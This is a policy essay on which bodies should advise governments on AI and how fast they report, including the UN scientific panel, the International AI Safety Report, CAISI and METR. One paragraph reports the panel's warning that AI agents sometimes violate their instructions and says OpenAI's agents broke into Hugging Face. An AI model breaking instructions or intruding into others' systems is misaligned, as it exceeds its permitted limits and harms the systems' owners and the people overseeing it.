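At the 2019 hearing, Blair argued that Congress should use each advisory body for what it was designed to do. Blair had a revived Office of Technology Assessment in mind, but the reasoning also applies to AI. A body that must report regularly can keep its members, staff and methods in place, whereas an academy usually assembles a new committee for each question.

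The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed such a body. Each working group would publish a report and an update six months later, plus extra reports on urgent topics. It would release drafts as soon as it approved them. A central committee could then base its annual report on findings that readers had already seen.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, drew a similar conclusion from experience. The British government set up the report, a review of research on advanced AI, after its 2023 AI summit. In October 2025 his team began publishing shorter Key Updates because the field was moving too quickly for one report a year.

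Under this division, academies would study questions such as who should be liable when an AI system causes harm, what data a labor ministry should collect, or how universities should train doctors who work with AI. But the answers partly depend on what AI can do, and an academy committee would have to get that information from the faster bodies. The reliability of those bodies therefore matters even to a sponsor who never uses them directly.

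### How the alternatives compare

| Body | Publication so far | Sees unpublished company evidence? | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | May 2024, January, October and November 2025, February 2026 | Not usually; it summarizes research | About 100 experts, with advisers from 30 countries |
| UN scientific panel on AI | July 2026, then yearly, with optional briefs | Not usually; it summarizes research | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
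| Government AI institutes | Tests of selected new models | Often, by agreement | The government, and their own technical work |
| METR | Tests of many new models, with larger updates | Sometimes, on terms the company accepts | Published methods and reputation |
| National Academies | Irregular | If a company volunteers it | Charter, committee and outside review |

According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, 100 experts produced the first full report. Nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD advised them. The procedures described in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* require the writers to say where and why experts disagree. The writers do not recommend policies, which probably makes it easier for so many countries to take part.

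The gaps between the International AI Safety Report's publications have ranged from about six weeks to eight and a half months, but events still overtook it. The January 2025 edition gave December 5, 2024 as its cutoff for new evidence, so readers could at least see where the evidence stopped. Fifteen days after the cutoff, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on several hard tests of reasoning and programming. Bengio added a note about o3 at the front. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then released its R1 reasoning model nine days before publication.

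The UN panel took ten months to produce a preliminary report, and much of that time went on finding members, as it does for an academy committee. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, from more than 2,600 applicants. They first met on March 3, 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and published the report four months later, on July 1. The panel now exists, so its next report should avoid the delay in finding members. The United Nations expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

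The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cited a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. METR's November estimate was 3.6 months, so the range was out of date in less than five months. The panel also warned that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions, and its main example came from laboratory tests. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which confirmed the warning and was more serious than the panel's example.

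An annual report can become much more dated than that. At the current rate, the time horizon of the best models grows tenfold in a year. The panel may publish thematic briefs between annual reports and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its members have also promised to revise their findings progressively. A ministry that wants to rely on the panel should check whether those briefs appear. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI.

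The panel's authority is less settled than its UN title suggests. Its members serve as individuals, and the report gives their "broad consensus", not the views of the UN or any government. The UN does not review or approve the findings, which protects the panel from political editing. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* called for itemized disclosures and a published method for weighing evidence and settling disagreements. The National Academies already have public rules on most of these matters, though they did not satisfy critics of the 2025 climate study.

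Government institutes can work closer to a model's release than an academy can. In August 2024 the US institute now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Claude Mythos Preview. But government institutes can also fall behind, as when DeepSeek released a newer model the day before CAISI published its tests of several DeepSeek models on September 30, 2025. An institute inside a government also cannot give its government the independent answer that an academy can.

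METR can also publish quickly, though in 2026 it had to replace tasks that had become too easy for the best models. It has no public mandate, and its staff mostly measure what AI can do, so an official still has to get advice elsewhere on what a law should require.

### Whether policymakers wait for reports

At the launch of the UN panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait." He was urging them to agree on shared rules before AI advanced further (UN News, 2026). The panel called the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence to act well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

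Governments sometimes wait for advice they asked for, if the delay is short. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI and asked a group of academic experts for guidance. They released a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June, and Newsom signed a narrower law that September. An academy study of average length would not have been ready in time. This case suggests that a nine-month wait is politically possible, though one case can't establish how governments behave in general.

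Three recent US Senate bills would also set short deadlines, and none would give the main work to the National Academies. The *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025* (2025) covers much the same subject as the study of AI and work, but three government departments would write the report. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, proposed by two Republicans and two Democrats, would have the Labor Department hold a workshop on how to measure and forecast AI's effects on jobs. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give CAISI a legal basis for assessing AI systems and have GAO, Congress's auditor, report on rules that impede AI.

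| Bill | Who would report | Deadline after enactment | Role for the National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce of the Future Act | Labor, Commerce and Education departments | Interim report in 6 months, final in 1 year | The departments consult them |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Labor Department | Workshop within 180 days, report 45 days later | Not on the list of required participants |
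| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | GAO, on regulatory barriers | 1 year | None in that provision |

The senators' PREPARE Act would keep one academy practice by requiring the labor secretary to invite experts with "materially different perspectives" on matters such as how fast AI will affect demand for workers. But the Labor Department would choose the experts and write the report, so critics of the administration would have less reason to trust it than an academy's.

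Three bills are too few to show that Congress has turned away from academies, and the deadlines they set may not be met. Congress gave the National Academies two years for the study of AI and work, and received it after nearly four. GAO may also struggle to deliver on time. It produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, and usually takes one to two years on such reports. The Workforce of the Future Act would also allow the departments three years between the final report and its update. If the current rate continued, the time horizon of the best models would grow a thousandfold in that time.

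### Whether a fast report carries less weight

No study mentioned here compares how lawmakers treat fast and slow academy reports on the same subject, but research on how they use science in general gives some clues. In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) studied congressional aides and the scientists and engineers who spend a year working in Congress as fellows. Both groups used scientific information more often to support positions their office had already taken than to form new ones.

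The researchers had expected fellows to use science more for new policies because they understood it better. Fellows did have less trouble using it, but they used it for the same purposes as other staff, in almost the same proportions. This suggests that a better report will not by itself make an office more open-minded. It also means that a report that comes too late to shape a law can still be useful to someone defending it.

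Speed matters more to the minority of users who haven't made up their minds. Akerlof and colleagues found that when staff were forming a new policy, they had more trouble with difficult presentation and with a lack of time, contacts and access. A short, clear report that arrives before a decision would address some of these problems, which a 200-page report would not do, however authoritative it was. Michael McCord, who worked on the 2019 review, told members at that year's House hearing that no advisory body could create more time in their day.

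Someone in the office also has to judge the advice. In interviews and a survey for a report by Harvard's Belfer Center, people who worked in or with Congress said that committee staff evaluate technical information and connect members with outside experts. These staff are the people an academy most needs to reach. They are also likely to know the difference between a consensus study and a consultation, so they won't treat a rapid report as being as authoritative as a slower one for long.

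The 41-day schedule of the 2025 climate study gave opponents something to attack, but the report was still useful. The risk of such attacks could be a good reason to pay for a longer study if companies are likely to fight the resulting decision in court, but it hardly matters to a ministry choosing which data to collect next year.

Blair gave another reason why a report that carries weight may not be useful. After Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, its requests for academy studies doubled, but they returned to the earlier trend a year later. Blair thought this was most likely because academy studies addressed policy at a different level from the work Congress had wanted from the office. If so, Congress would have needed a different kind of report as well as a faster one.

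### Evidence that companies hold

Some of the most important evidence about frontier AI never appears in a paper. A company may know how a model behaved before its safety training, how often users misuse it, or what an unreleased model can do. An academy has no power to demand this information. It can ask for a closed briefing, but the company can refuse or show only its best results.

Even a generous briefing causes problems for a consensus study, because the study's outside reviewers would need to see the same material and readers could not check it. A committee could keep such evidence out of its main conclusions, or state which conclusions depend on the evidence and which outsider has examined it.

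Government institutes are better placed, but the pending legislation would not open their files to academies. Under the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, CAISI would assess AI systems using public information and whatever companies chose to give it. Only CAISI and the company could see material the company considered confidential. CAISI could publish combined results that didn't identify anyone. But there are so few companies at the frontier that readers might easily guess whose model a result described, so CAISI might publish very little.

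These protections exist because companies that expect a leak or a lawsuit will share less, and the bill gives CAISI no new power to make them share anything. But an academy committee that wanted the raw results would still have to ask each company separately.

Independent evaluators face a similar trade-off. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it access to the model's written reasoning and answered questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before METR published it. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. An academy that does not let sponsors edit its reports would find it hard to accept the same terms from a company it was assessing.

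It therefore makes sense for an institute or evaluator to test the model first and publish what it can. An academy committee can then compare those results with other evidence and advise on what to do. If a sponsor asks an academy to certify an unreleased model, the academy would have to vouch for facts that only the company can supply.

### Choosing a body

A sponsor can usually narrow the choice with four questions, asked in this order:

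1. When will someone make the decision? Count back from that date, allow several weeks for officials to read and use the advice, and treat the result as the release date. If funding isn't in place, subtract the time needed for a contract as well.
2. How settled is the evidence? Look for an earlier assessment to build on and for results from more than one independent group. If experts disagree about how to measure the problem, expect a description of the disagreement instead of a single answer.
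3. Does the decision-maker need recommendations? An official who already knows the options may need only a review of the evidence. One who has to defend a costly choice may need an institution to recommend it.
4. Does the answer depend on private data? If so, find out who can obtain the data before hiring anyone to interpret it.

The answers point to different bodies:

| Situation | Body or format to use |
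|---|---|
| The decision is days or a few weeks away | A legislature's research service or a government institute, with experts suggested by an academy |
| The decision is two to six months away, and officials need only a summary of published evidence | Rapid expert consultation |
| The decision is two to six months away, and officials need recommendations on a narrow question with a solid baseline | Fast-track study, if the money is ready |
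| The decision is two or more years away, and the issue is contested but changes slowly | Consensus study, with an interim report |
| Officials need to follow AI's general progress | International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and METR |
| The answer depends on an unreleased model | Government institute or independent evaluator, then an academy if officials need advice on policy |
| The decision is close and the evidence is unsettled | A temporary decision with a review date, and an academy study before the review |

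Two situations often apply at once, in which case the sponsor should split the question. Giving all of it to the most prestigious body delays the quick parts and may leave too little time for the slower ones.

Suppose that in early December 2026 a congressional committee is considering a bill that would require AI companies to have outsiders test a new model's hacking abilities before releasing it. The vote is on June 15, 2027, and staff need six weeks to turn advice into legal text, so they must have the advice by May 4, five months away.

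A consensus study would arrive too late, between December 2028 and March 2029, because contracting takes six to nine months and the average study takes 18 months. A fast-track study is possible, but if it took 73 days, as the vaccine committee's did, an academy would have to announce it by February 20. A new federal contract would probably take too long, so the academy would need an existing contract or its own money.

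The evidence is stronger on some questions than on others. Other industries have long experience with outside testing, and a committee could learn from how regulators prevent aircraft makers or drug companies from choosing lenient testers. But the cybersecurity consultation acknowledged that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI carries out cyberattacks or defends against them, so a fast committee could not responsibly set a score above which a model must not be released.

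The lawmakers need recommendations, because they have to decide who may test, who pays and what the testers must publish. They also need private data, because the bill concerns models not yet public. CAISI could tell them how long its tests take, how much access companies have allowed and what went wrong, without revealing any company's results.

So the committee should now ask CAISI to report on its testing experience by the end of February and ask an academy for a fast-track study of how to keep outside testers independent. The bill can set the duty to test and leave the technical thresholds to an agency that can change them. If the academy can't announce the study by February 20, the committee should ask for a rapid expert consultation on testing in other industries and write the recommendations itself.

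The bill could also require a consensus study, starting after the first year of results, of whether the tests detect dangerous abilities. The committee would then have a record to examine and could judge how the rule worked without having to predict the next model. Congress should provide the money in the same law and have the contract ready before that year ends, or the study will start months late.
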